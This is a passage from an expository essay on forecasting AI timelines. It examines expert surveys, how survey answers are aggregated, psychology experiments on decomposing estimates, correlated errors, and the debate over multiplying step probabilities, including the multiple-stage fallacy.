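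The numbers also look like guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. People who had calculated a date would be unlikely to give round numbers so often, though some may have rounded to avoid false precision.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. In the 2024 round, the date for machines doing all jobs was 56 years later than the date for machines doing all tasks, and the gap was wider in every earlier round. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and said they didn't know the cause.

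One possible reply is that the two definitions really differ. A respondent may think a surgeon's job is more than a series of tasks, or may picture tasks as desk work and occupations as including physical work. She may also take FAOL to mean that companies have actually replaced their workers. The survey's instructions included "Think feasibility, not adoption", but this misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

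The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL question did not. People who expected a war or a collapse in research could therefore give later dates for FAOL. This can explain only a small part of the gap. The median HLMI answer reached 50% after 20 years, while the median FAOL answer was still at 10% after 40. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would have to give science no more than a 20% chance of continuing undisturbed for 40 years, since 20% of 50% is 10%, and hardly anyone seems to plan their career on that assumption.

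The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to give dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and most often chose one in computing and mathematics. People may well give a later date for automating all jobs after thinking of one that seems very hard to automate. If so, briefly thinking about examples can change an expert's date by decades. It isn't clear which date is better, because the FAOL respondents had considered some of the difficult cases, but naming an especially difficult one could also have made their dates too late.

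Adamczewski found that people reported the HLMI results, which give the earlier date, far more widely than the FAOL results. AI Impacts contributed to this when it announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). It gave 37 years until HLMI as the headline and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

### What averaging can and can't fix

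The average of unstable individual answers can still be informative. If one researcher's guess is by chance ten years too early and another's is ten years too late, the errors cancel. With about 850 people in each half of the 2023 sample, very little of this random error remains in the average. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points, and the standard error of the average can't exceed 50/√850, or about 1.7 points.

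Averaging many answers doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. The two versions of the HLMI question produced median probabilities 20 points apart for the same 20 years, and surveying ten times as many people would only measure this gap more precisely. Grace and colleagues give both versions equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. This is a sensible compromise, but the truth could be outside the range of both. They also warn that the confidence interval in their 2023 graph is narrower because a larger sample estimates researchers' average view more precisely, not because researchers agree more.

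The changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so any bias in the wording should affect each round about equally. In 2023, even the group that gave later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. So researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, though their forecasts hadn't necessarily become more accurate.

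Grace says that people should treat the survey's dates as rough estimates and that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. She defends the survey by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing about AI, since both regulating it and leaving it alone are bets on how it will develop. The guesses of many well-informed people may then be better than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision. That seems right, but it's an argument for consulting surveys when nothing better is available, and it doesn't establish how good the alternatives are.

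### How the summary changes the date

Analysts have to decide how to combine the survey answers, and Adamczewski tested how much these decisions affect the result. The next table compares his preferred summary of the 2023 answers with his rerun of the original method. The rerun gives a 50% date for FAOL of 2110, compared with the published 2116.

| Summary of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
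|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same respondents expect full automation in 2047, 2073 or 2110, depending on who analyzes their answers. Adamczewski made one large change by combining HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast. This is fairer than choosing one of them for the headline if the two terms describe the same event, but if respondents had different events in mind, the combined date describes neither. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

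He also used the median instead of the average. If five researchers gave FAOL chances of 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90% by 2040, the average would be 20%, nearly all of it due to one person, while the median would be 2%. If they gave 99%, 99%, 98%, 95% and 10% for a much later year, the average would be 80% and the median 98%. The average thus starts higher and finishes lower than the median, which is how the FAOL forecast can take until 2843 to reach 80%.

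The median can also mislead when opinion is split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who considered FAOL almost impossible and another who considered it almost certain. For later forecast years, the median moves from one cluster to the other, which makes the group look far more confident than it is. Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median is better as "very low". He chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether analysts combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

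Averaging the years people gave doesn't work, because a few gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70. The geometric mean of the odds, which some statisticians recommend, fails here because it is so sensitive to extreme probabilities. If one forecast is 10% and another drops from 1% to 0.1%, the combined forecast falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, whereas the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the whole result zero, and for almost every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

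The gamma curves mattered much less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined dates hardly changed.

Adamczewski was most confident about showing how much the experts disagree, a change that doesn't affect the date. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. When the survey asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "Not much" and only 10% said "A lot". Adamczewski advises against publishing a single median year, and suggests saying that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and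 likely (80%) by 2103.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round. The Forecasting Research Institute instead returns to the same people, and the experts among them are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
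- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Systems are compared with how well professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people improve. It is demanding because a system that outperformed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants would still not meet it if it were only as good as an average architect.

The panel forecast the arrival of AGI indirectly. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened at all. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

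The median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree on AGI this century. Including the 20% chance that it won't, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which is about 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between the 50% and 75% points. These figures are approximate, since the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

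Letting the panel decide whether AGI has arrived gives the question a rule for resolving it, which the HLMI question lacks. However, panelists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An expert who is sure that AGI will exist in 2040 should give a later year if she expects the others to take five years to agree.

Votes also led the organisers to misreport some of the panel's forecasts in 2025. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would vote for a given outcome, but the organisers presented these shares as the probability of that outcome. They later corrected the description. The predicted share can be much higher or lower than the probability of a majority. If a panelist is certain that 30 out of 100 colleagues will say that progress has been rapid, her predicted share is 30%, but she gives almost no chance to a majority saying so. For the 2026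 question, panelists instead give the probability that the share will exceed one half, which avoids this confusion.

Surveying the same people twice also shows how stable their answers are. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale whose highest level, 10, describes changes as large as the rise of humans. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose by only 0.20. One point is a generous margin when the average is close to 8, so the individual ratings weren't especially stable, but many of the changes cancelled out.

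The panel's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 aren't directly comparable, because the questions and the respondents differed. AI Impacts' date is earlier even though HLMI is in some ways harder to achieve. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labor, whereas the panel's AGI can cost five times as much. But the panel required a commercial product and the agreement of a majority, and its experts came from a wider range of professions. Nobody has randomly assigned the two questions within one group of experts, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

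Under a less demanding definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside their training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such AI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. However, 52.4% also thought that reaching AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field.

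## What splitting a question into parts does to accuracy

Instead of relying on an overall impression of when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster can decompose the question into smaller ones. Nobody can check yet whether this gives a more accurate date. But psychologists have tested decomposition on questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Decomposition sometimes removed enormous errors, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made a good guess worse.

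### Quantities with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. (J. Scott Armstrong is not the Armstrong who studied the 95 AI predictions.) About half of the students estimated each quantity directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. To estimate how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970, these students estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of color film. With invented answers, the calculation might be

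200 million ÷ 4 × 80% × 30% × 5 × 70% = 42 million packs.

The true number was 51 million.

The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. If the true answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. Three groups of about 50 students took the test, and the table lists their median error ratios in order. The first group answered only the three middle questions.

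| Question | True answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

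Decomposition did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons, and only slightly. It usually helped more on questions that students knew less about. Across all three groups, 64% of the direct tobacco estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

The size of the gain is very uncertain because each number in the table comes from only about 25 students. For tobacco, decomposition reduced the median error by a factor of 49 in the first group but only 1.6 in the third. The researchers told the third group to use the full 15 minutes, and its direct estimates for film and tobacco were more accurate than the other two groups'. Decomposition may therefore help partly by making people think for longer, although the researchers also changed the order and wording of the questions for this group.

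### Why the size of the number matters

In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study with 16 questions. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalyzed 11 of them. Six, such as the number of cigarettes, had answers of more than seven digits, and people's guesses varied widely. On these questions, the typical error of the group's pooled estimate fell from a factor of 99.3 to a factor of 3.0 with decomposition. The other five, such as the number of physicians, had smaller answers that people roughly agreed on, and the typical error rose from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

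MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation is that people have no feeling for very large numbers and so replace them with ones that seem more reasonable. Their own embarrassing example was the 1975 article, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, a thousand times too many. The mistake survived proofreading, and other papers repeated the number unquestioned.

The reanalysis wasn't a fair test of this idea because the researchers had chosen the cut-offs after seeing the data. So they recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon, randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed versions of ten new questions, and collected 1,078 estimates.

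| Question | True answer | Direct error | Decomposed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.54 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
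| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of large numbers, although the gains for shoes and pants could easily be due to chance. It worsened three of the four estimates of small numbers.

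MacGregor and Armstrong call the typical gain for large numbers nearly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other, so going from an error of 100 to 80 counts as much as going from 21 to 1. Dividing the ratios instead gives a typical gain of about three- or fourfold, and the typical loss for small numbers, which they give as 458%, becomes a factor of about 1.5. The error for car accidents also can't be exactly right. A quarter of the decomposed answers were too low by a factor of about 20 or more. Even if all the others had been perfect, the average error would be at least 2.1, which is still far better than 93.

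MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, again recommends decomposition mainly for very uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or measured in an unfamiliar unit. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Forecasting Principles* that the review covered three studies with 15 tests and found that decomposition reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the most striking results in the tables, and it comes from a small literature in which the same few researchers ran most of the favorable experiments.

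### Medians and intervals

Participants in these experiments gave single numbers, but a timeline forecast should also include a measure of uncertainty. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) had people give five points of a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. Some did this directly, and others did it for parts chosen either by the experimenters or by themselves. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or the calibration of the distributions, whoever chose the parts.

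Splitting the question into parts changed the direction of the errors. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, and many true answers were above their 99th percentile estimates. People who split the question tended to guess too high, and many true answers were below their 1st percentile estimates.

MacGregor and Armstrong's data show a similar upward shift. In eight of their ten problems, both the lower and upper quartiles of the answers were higher with decomposition. On the question about Argentine immigrants, where the true answer was 2,800, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000 without decomposition and from about 4,000 to 550,000 with it. Decomposition may therefore have done well on large numbers partly because direct guesses were far too low and almost anything that raised them would have helped. This would also explain why it did badly on numbers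 that people hadn't underestimated much.

The evidence that decomposition helps people judge their own uncertainty is also weak. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their answers were to be within 10% of the truth. People who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. People who used decomposition expected 32.6% to be that close, and 9.0% were. Overconfidence fell from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points only because people became less confident, since their answers were no more likely to be close to the truth. Decomposition improved the central estimate for some very large quantities, but these studies did not show that it reliably improves intervals.

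There has been little research since then. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the blogger niplav (2024), found that only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. One such study, by Edmundson in 1990, found that people extended a data series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately.

niplav also ran an informal test on the language model GPT-4, using 100 Metaculus questions that had been settled after its training. On the logarithmic score, the model's average penalty was 0.439 when it answered directly and 0.206 when it listed the necessary conditions for an event and multiplied their probabilities. But the instructions for direct answers told the model to give only a number, so it had no room to reason. niplav suspected that the extra thinking explained the improvement, and it could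 explain some of the students' gains in 1975 as well.

### How errors combine

When we multiply estimates, their errors multiply too. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. It is easier to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log(A × B × C) = log A + log B + log C.

With base-10 logarithms, an error of 1.0 means an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.3 means a factor of about two.

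Suppose the direct guess has a typical error of 1.0, measured as a standard deviation. The forecaster splits the question into three factors, each with a typical error of 0.4 (a factor of 2.5). If the errors are independent, we add their squares and take the square root:

√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = √0.48 = 0.69.

The typical error is now a factor of 4.9 instead of ten. That is about 0.69 orders of magnitude, less than the 1.2 from adding the three errors together, because an estimate that is too high often partly offsets one that is too low.

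If the errors are correlated, they cancel less often. We then have to add a term for each of the three pairs, which is twice the correlation times the two errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is

√(0.48 + 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) = √0.96 = 0.98.

This is a factor of 9.5, so the forecaster gains almost nothing by estimating three things instead of one. The gain falls to zero at a correlation of about 0.54, and above that a direct guess would be more accurate.

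For n factors with the same error s and the same correlation r between every pair, the combined error is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)r)).

The same term, 1 + (n − 1)r, is why 30 correlated milestones counted as only a few independent ones. The next table gives the combined error when each part has an error of 0.4.

| Correlation between errors | Two parts | Three parts | Six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
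| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.40 |

Splitting a question into more parts doesn't always improve accuracy. Six parts with independent errors are no better than three whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, unless the finer split makes each part easier to estimate. Correlated errors are also very plausible when one person estimates every part. Someone who is too optimistic about AI could overestimate how fast companies will add computing power, how fast algorithms will improve and how much AI will speed up research.

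Ignoring the correlation also makes intervals too narrow. Suppose the forecaster assumes independence and calculates an 80% interval from the error of 0.69. If the correlation is really 0.5, her interval will contain the true answer only about 64% of the time.

If the rule for combining estimates divides one by another, errors in the same direction partly cancel, so correlated errors aren't always harmful. A forecaster who overestimates both how far AI still has to go and how fast it is improving may get about the right number of years.

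Adding parts is also safer than multiplying them. If a company forecasts sales in four regions and every forecast is 20% too high, the total is 20% too high. If it instead multiplies four factors that are each 20% too high, the result is too high by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. This is why MacGregor's review warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

A weighted average has a similar advantage. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students assessed 32 general knowledge questions in two ways. They gave some probabilities directly and built others from conditional probabilities. For example, a person might think a statement 90% likely if some related fact is true and 30% likely if it isn't, and give the related fact a 60% chance. Her probability for the statement is then

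0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

The combined probabilities were more accurate on a quadratic score like Brier's, and more consistent when the students answered the same questions again. This is probably because averaging reduces random errors and pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle.

### How the choice of parts changes the answer

Two people with the same beliefs can get different answers to a question if they split it differently. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in their 1994 paper on support theory. They asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen American death was due to various causes. People who considered natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others considered the same category in three parts and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

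According to support theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting A into named possibilities usually increases its total support, because naming a possibility can remind people of it or make it seem more important. Suppose "something delays AI" has a support of 2 and "nothing delays AI" has a support of 3. The judged probability of a delay is 2/5, or 40%. If the forecaster then considers a war, a chip shortage and strict regulation separately, and each has a support of 1, the probability rises to 3/6, or 50%, without any new evidence. Listing ways AI could advance quickly would lower the judged probability of a delay. Splitting doesn't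 necessarily make the estimate less accurate, since the people in Tversky and Koehler's experiment had underestimated natural causes. But someone who chooses which side of the question to split can push the estimate in either direction.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a related problem when analysts give people a fixed list of outcomes. People seem to start by assigning every outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen ran five studies, some with separate events and others with numerical ranges. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

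For example, suppose Maya believes there is a 40% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, but her answers fall halfway between her beliefs and an equal split across the options on the form. If the options are "by 2040" and "later or never", an equal split gives the first 50%, so she answers 45%. If they are 2027–2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2040 and "later or never", an equal split gives the three periods up to 2040 a total of 75%, so her answers for them add up to 57.5%. The second form moves her median from after 2040 to before it, although her beliefs haven't changed. The halfway figure is invented, and a real expert's answers might be closer to their beliefs.

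Forecasters can check whether their choice of split is affecting the forecast by splitting the question in more than one way. If two reasonable splits give very different dates, at least one of those dates depends heavily on how the question was split. MacGregor's review recommends splitting a question in several ways and combining the results.

### When to decompose

The forecaster should know the parts better than the whole, not just feel that they are easier. People in Henrion and colleagues' experiment said the parts were easier but were no more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying the question on about 20 people first and checking whether their estimates of the parts, and the combined answer, vary less than their direct guesses. They recommend this for quantities that people are very unsure about and expect to have at least seven digits. But this test can't detect an error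 that everyone shares. People's direct guesses for car accidents were fairly close together, mostly between 100,000 and 1.5 million, but the true number was 24.1 million.

AI timelines meet only half of this recommendation. Experts are very unsure of the date, but the number of years until human-level AI probably has only one to three digits. The most similar questions in the 1994 experiment may be those about immigrants and bank failures, where decomposition reduced accuracy. The case for splitting is stronger for some quantities that the date depends on, such as the number of calculations needed to train an AI system, because they are enormous. Forecasters can also measure some of these quantities instead of guessing them. The participants in 1994 had to guess the population of the United States, and the median guess in the immigrants problem was off by a factor of nearly two, an error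 they could have avoided by checking an almanac.

*Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) found that people could learn to build useful decompositions of their own, but that one piece of misinformation could seriously bias the result. The facts used in a calculation therefore need checking.

The errors also have to be weakly correlated, or small enough that the correlation doesn't matter. Different experts can estimate different parts, preferably from different data, so that one person's optimism doesn't affect every part. If the experts still share assumptions, the forecaster should include the correlation in the calculation and accept a wider interval.

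Finally, the rule for combining the parts has to be correct. To estimate tobacco production, the students had to estimate how much Americans consumed and what share of the crop was exported. If that share is a third, total production is consumption divided by two-thirds, or 1.5 times consumption. Adding a third to consumption would give only 1.33 times consumption. A rule that works for medians can also fail for intervals. If a forecaster multiplies the 90th percentiles of three independent, equally uncertain factors, she gets roughly the 99th percentile of the product, because all three are unlikely to be that high at once. She should instead draw a random value for each factor, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times to see how the product varies. If the errors are correlated, the values she draws should be too.

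## Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of required steps

The students who estimated tobacco production split up a quantity. Forecasters can also split up an event, by listing the steps that all have to happen by a certain date and multiplying their probabilities. For three steps A, B and C, the formula is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose human-level AI by some date requires new algorithms, cheaper chips and enough electricity. A forecaster gives the algorithms a 50% chance, cheaper chips 60% if the algorithms exist, and enough electricity 80% if both exist. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%. This multiplication is valid as long as each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The list should also include only steps that human-level AI requires.

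### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest was about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they called transformative AGI. They set the acceptable cost at $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. They stressed that superhuman AI wouldn't count if it cost more, and neither would cheap AI that did only some jobs well.

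| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
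| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps alone bring the probability down to about 1%, so the forecast would be very low even if nothing derailed progress.

Sanders explained some of the numbers in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sanders argued that AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. A program can learn a board game quickly because a computer can simulate millions of games, but self-driving cars have had to learn partly on real roads. One commenter replied that companies can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel, which should shorten the learning time at least tenfold.

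The same commenter was most skeptical about the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had based it on the human brain, assuming that matching it takes about a million calculations each time a synapse (a connection between neurons) fires. The commenter objected that AI already matches people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power this implies. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the estimate of computing power by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability and raise the final result to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

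No single step matters as much as the typical probability across all ten:

| Probability of each step | All ten steps |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The ten probabilities in the 2043 forecast multiply to the same result as ten steps at 58% each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a result above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% was unlikely. A result above 10% requires a probability of about 79% for the typical step. Whether that is unreasonable depends on the steps. Two people who differ by only 20 points on each step can reach forecasts that differ by a factor of 18.

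Some evidence since the June 2023 forecast bears most directly on the algorithms. In 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by 2030 AI would complete tasks on METR's benchmark that take a person eight hours, with 80% success. This is a reason to raise the first probability, but success at such tasks doesn't show that AI could learn a job like teaching children to swim, which Sanders brought up. There is less reason to raise the probability for robots, since 80,000 Hours describes robotics as lagging behind other AI.

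The derailment steps have changed a little because time has passed. Together they implied a 38% chance that progress would avoid derailment for about 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding it for the remaining 17 or so is 44%, which raises the final result from 0.40% to only 0.46%. The cost step, which lowers the forecast the most, is harder to update because nobody can measure what AGI costs to run until a system can do the work.

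### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that this way of forecasting can make almost anything look improbable, an error he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, retold in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so at most a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

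By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's numbers implied only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The original 2% could still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. But if the chance of passing both remaining stages was 75%, a 2% total would require a chance of about 40% at each of the first four. Silver's more likely mistake was to estimate the later stages without fully imagining that Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

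An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard. If it is easy, each of ten required steps has an 80% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 40% chance. Any single step therefore has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. But the chance that all ten succeed is 11% in the easy case and 0.01% in the hard case, which averages to 5.4%. Using 60% throughout makes her forecast nine times too low. Each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so if the earlier steps succeed, she should give the second step 67%, the third 72% and the tenth almost 80%. Ignoring correlated errors in the parts of a quantity causes a similar problem.

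Yudkowsky's second complaint was that people overlook other routes to the outcome. The commenter on the 2043 forecast thought it had this problem, because better algorithms can make up for slower chips and better AI can make up for clumsy robots. In his analogy, five normally distributed numbers each have a 50% chance of being above their own mean. Multiplying those chances gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, as the probability that their sum is above its mean. The correct probability is 50%, because a high number can offset a low one.

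Suppose AGI requires computing to become a million times more effective, and that algorithms, chips and spending each have an independent, even chance of contributing at least a factor of 100. Requiring all three to reach 100 gives a probability of 12.5%. But if their contributions are distributed symmetrically around 100 on a logarithmic scale, the chance that their product reaches a million is 50%. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the mistake is treating three contributions to one total as three separate requirements.

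A third problem is that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95% but a cautious forecaster says 85%, her product is 20% instead of 60%. Someone who wants an outcome to look unlikely can exploit this by listing more steps. Readers who have learned that people are often overconfident may be especially easy to fool, because 95% looks rash to them. But if an event requires many steps and is still likely to happen, its steps must have probabilities this high.

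### Replies to the objection

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected this criticism. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, and that a forecaster could make the mistake of leaving out parallel paths or failing to condition each step's probability on the success of earlier steps. They thought they had avoided both errors. Their steps didn't assume any particular algorithm, and some of their conditional probabilities were very different from their unconditional ones. For example, they would have given the massive growth in chips and power far less than 46% if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

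They may still have conditioned too little. Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that the probability of a depression came from a historical rate of about 0.5% a year, although the earlier steps describe a world with AI that can cheaply do nearly every job. Sanders replied that such AI can't help build the chips needed to create it. He expected increasingly useful AI in the 2030s, but doubted it would speed things up much. In his example, if AI did half the work of a company with 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, but the remaining half would then hold them up. He and his first critic agreed that their biggest disagreement was probably about how fast AI can improve itself. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement should give the later steps much higher probabilities, because success at the first few would make the others far easier.

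Sanders had a good answer to anyone who read the 70% for war as the probability of peace: he had counted only wars that would delay AGI beyond 2043, and most wouldn't. But in his chain of steps, war can only lower the probability of AGI by 2043. The second critic saw perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by then more likely, and no step accounts for that possibility.

Sanders also denied that 0.4% is overconfident, arguing that it comes from being uncertain about every step, while a critic who expects AGI by 2043 has to be confident about all of them. But 0.4% is still a confident forecast. On the logarithmic score, its penalty would be 5.5 if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, compared with 2.1 for a forecast of 12%. If transformative AGI didn't arrive by then, the 0.4% forecast would do better by only about 0.12.

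In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method in general. He was replying to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman wrote that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that the alternative routes he knew of were too unlikely to matter. He also said he hadn't been looking for reasons to say no, because he had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to 75%.

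Kaufman mainly argued that listing the steps counteracts the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Someone who pictures only the finished product can easily forget that one failed step is enough to prevent it. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of steps to predict what share of visitors will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the share directly. But a business can measure how many of its visitors complete each step, and nobody has comparable data for the steps to AGI. Yudkowsky called the method "a doomed methodology", which goes too far given how well it works for businesses, but their success doesn't show that it works when every probability is a guess.

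### Products and direct estimates from the same people

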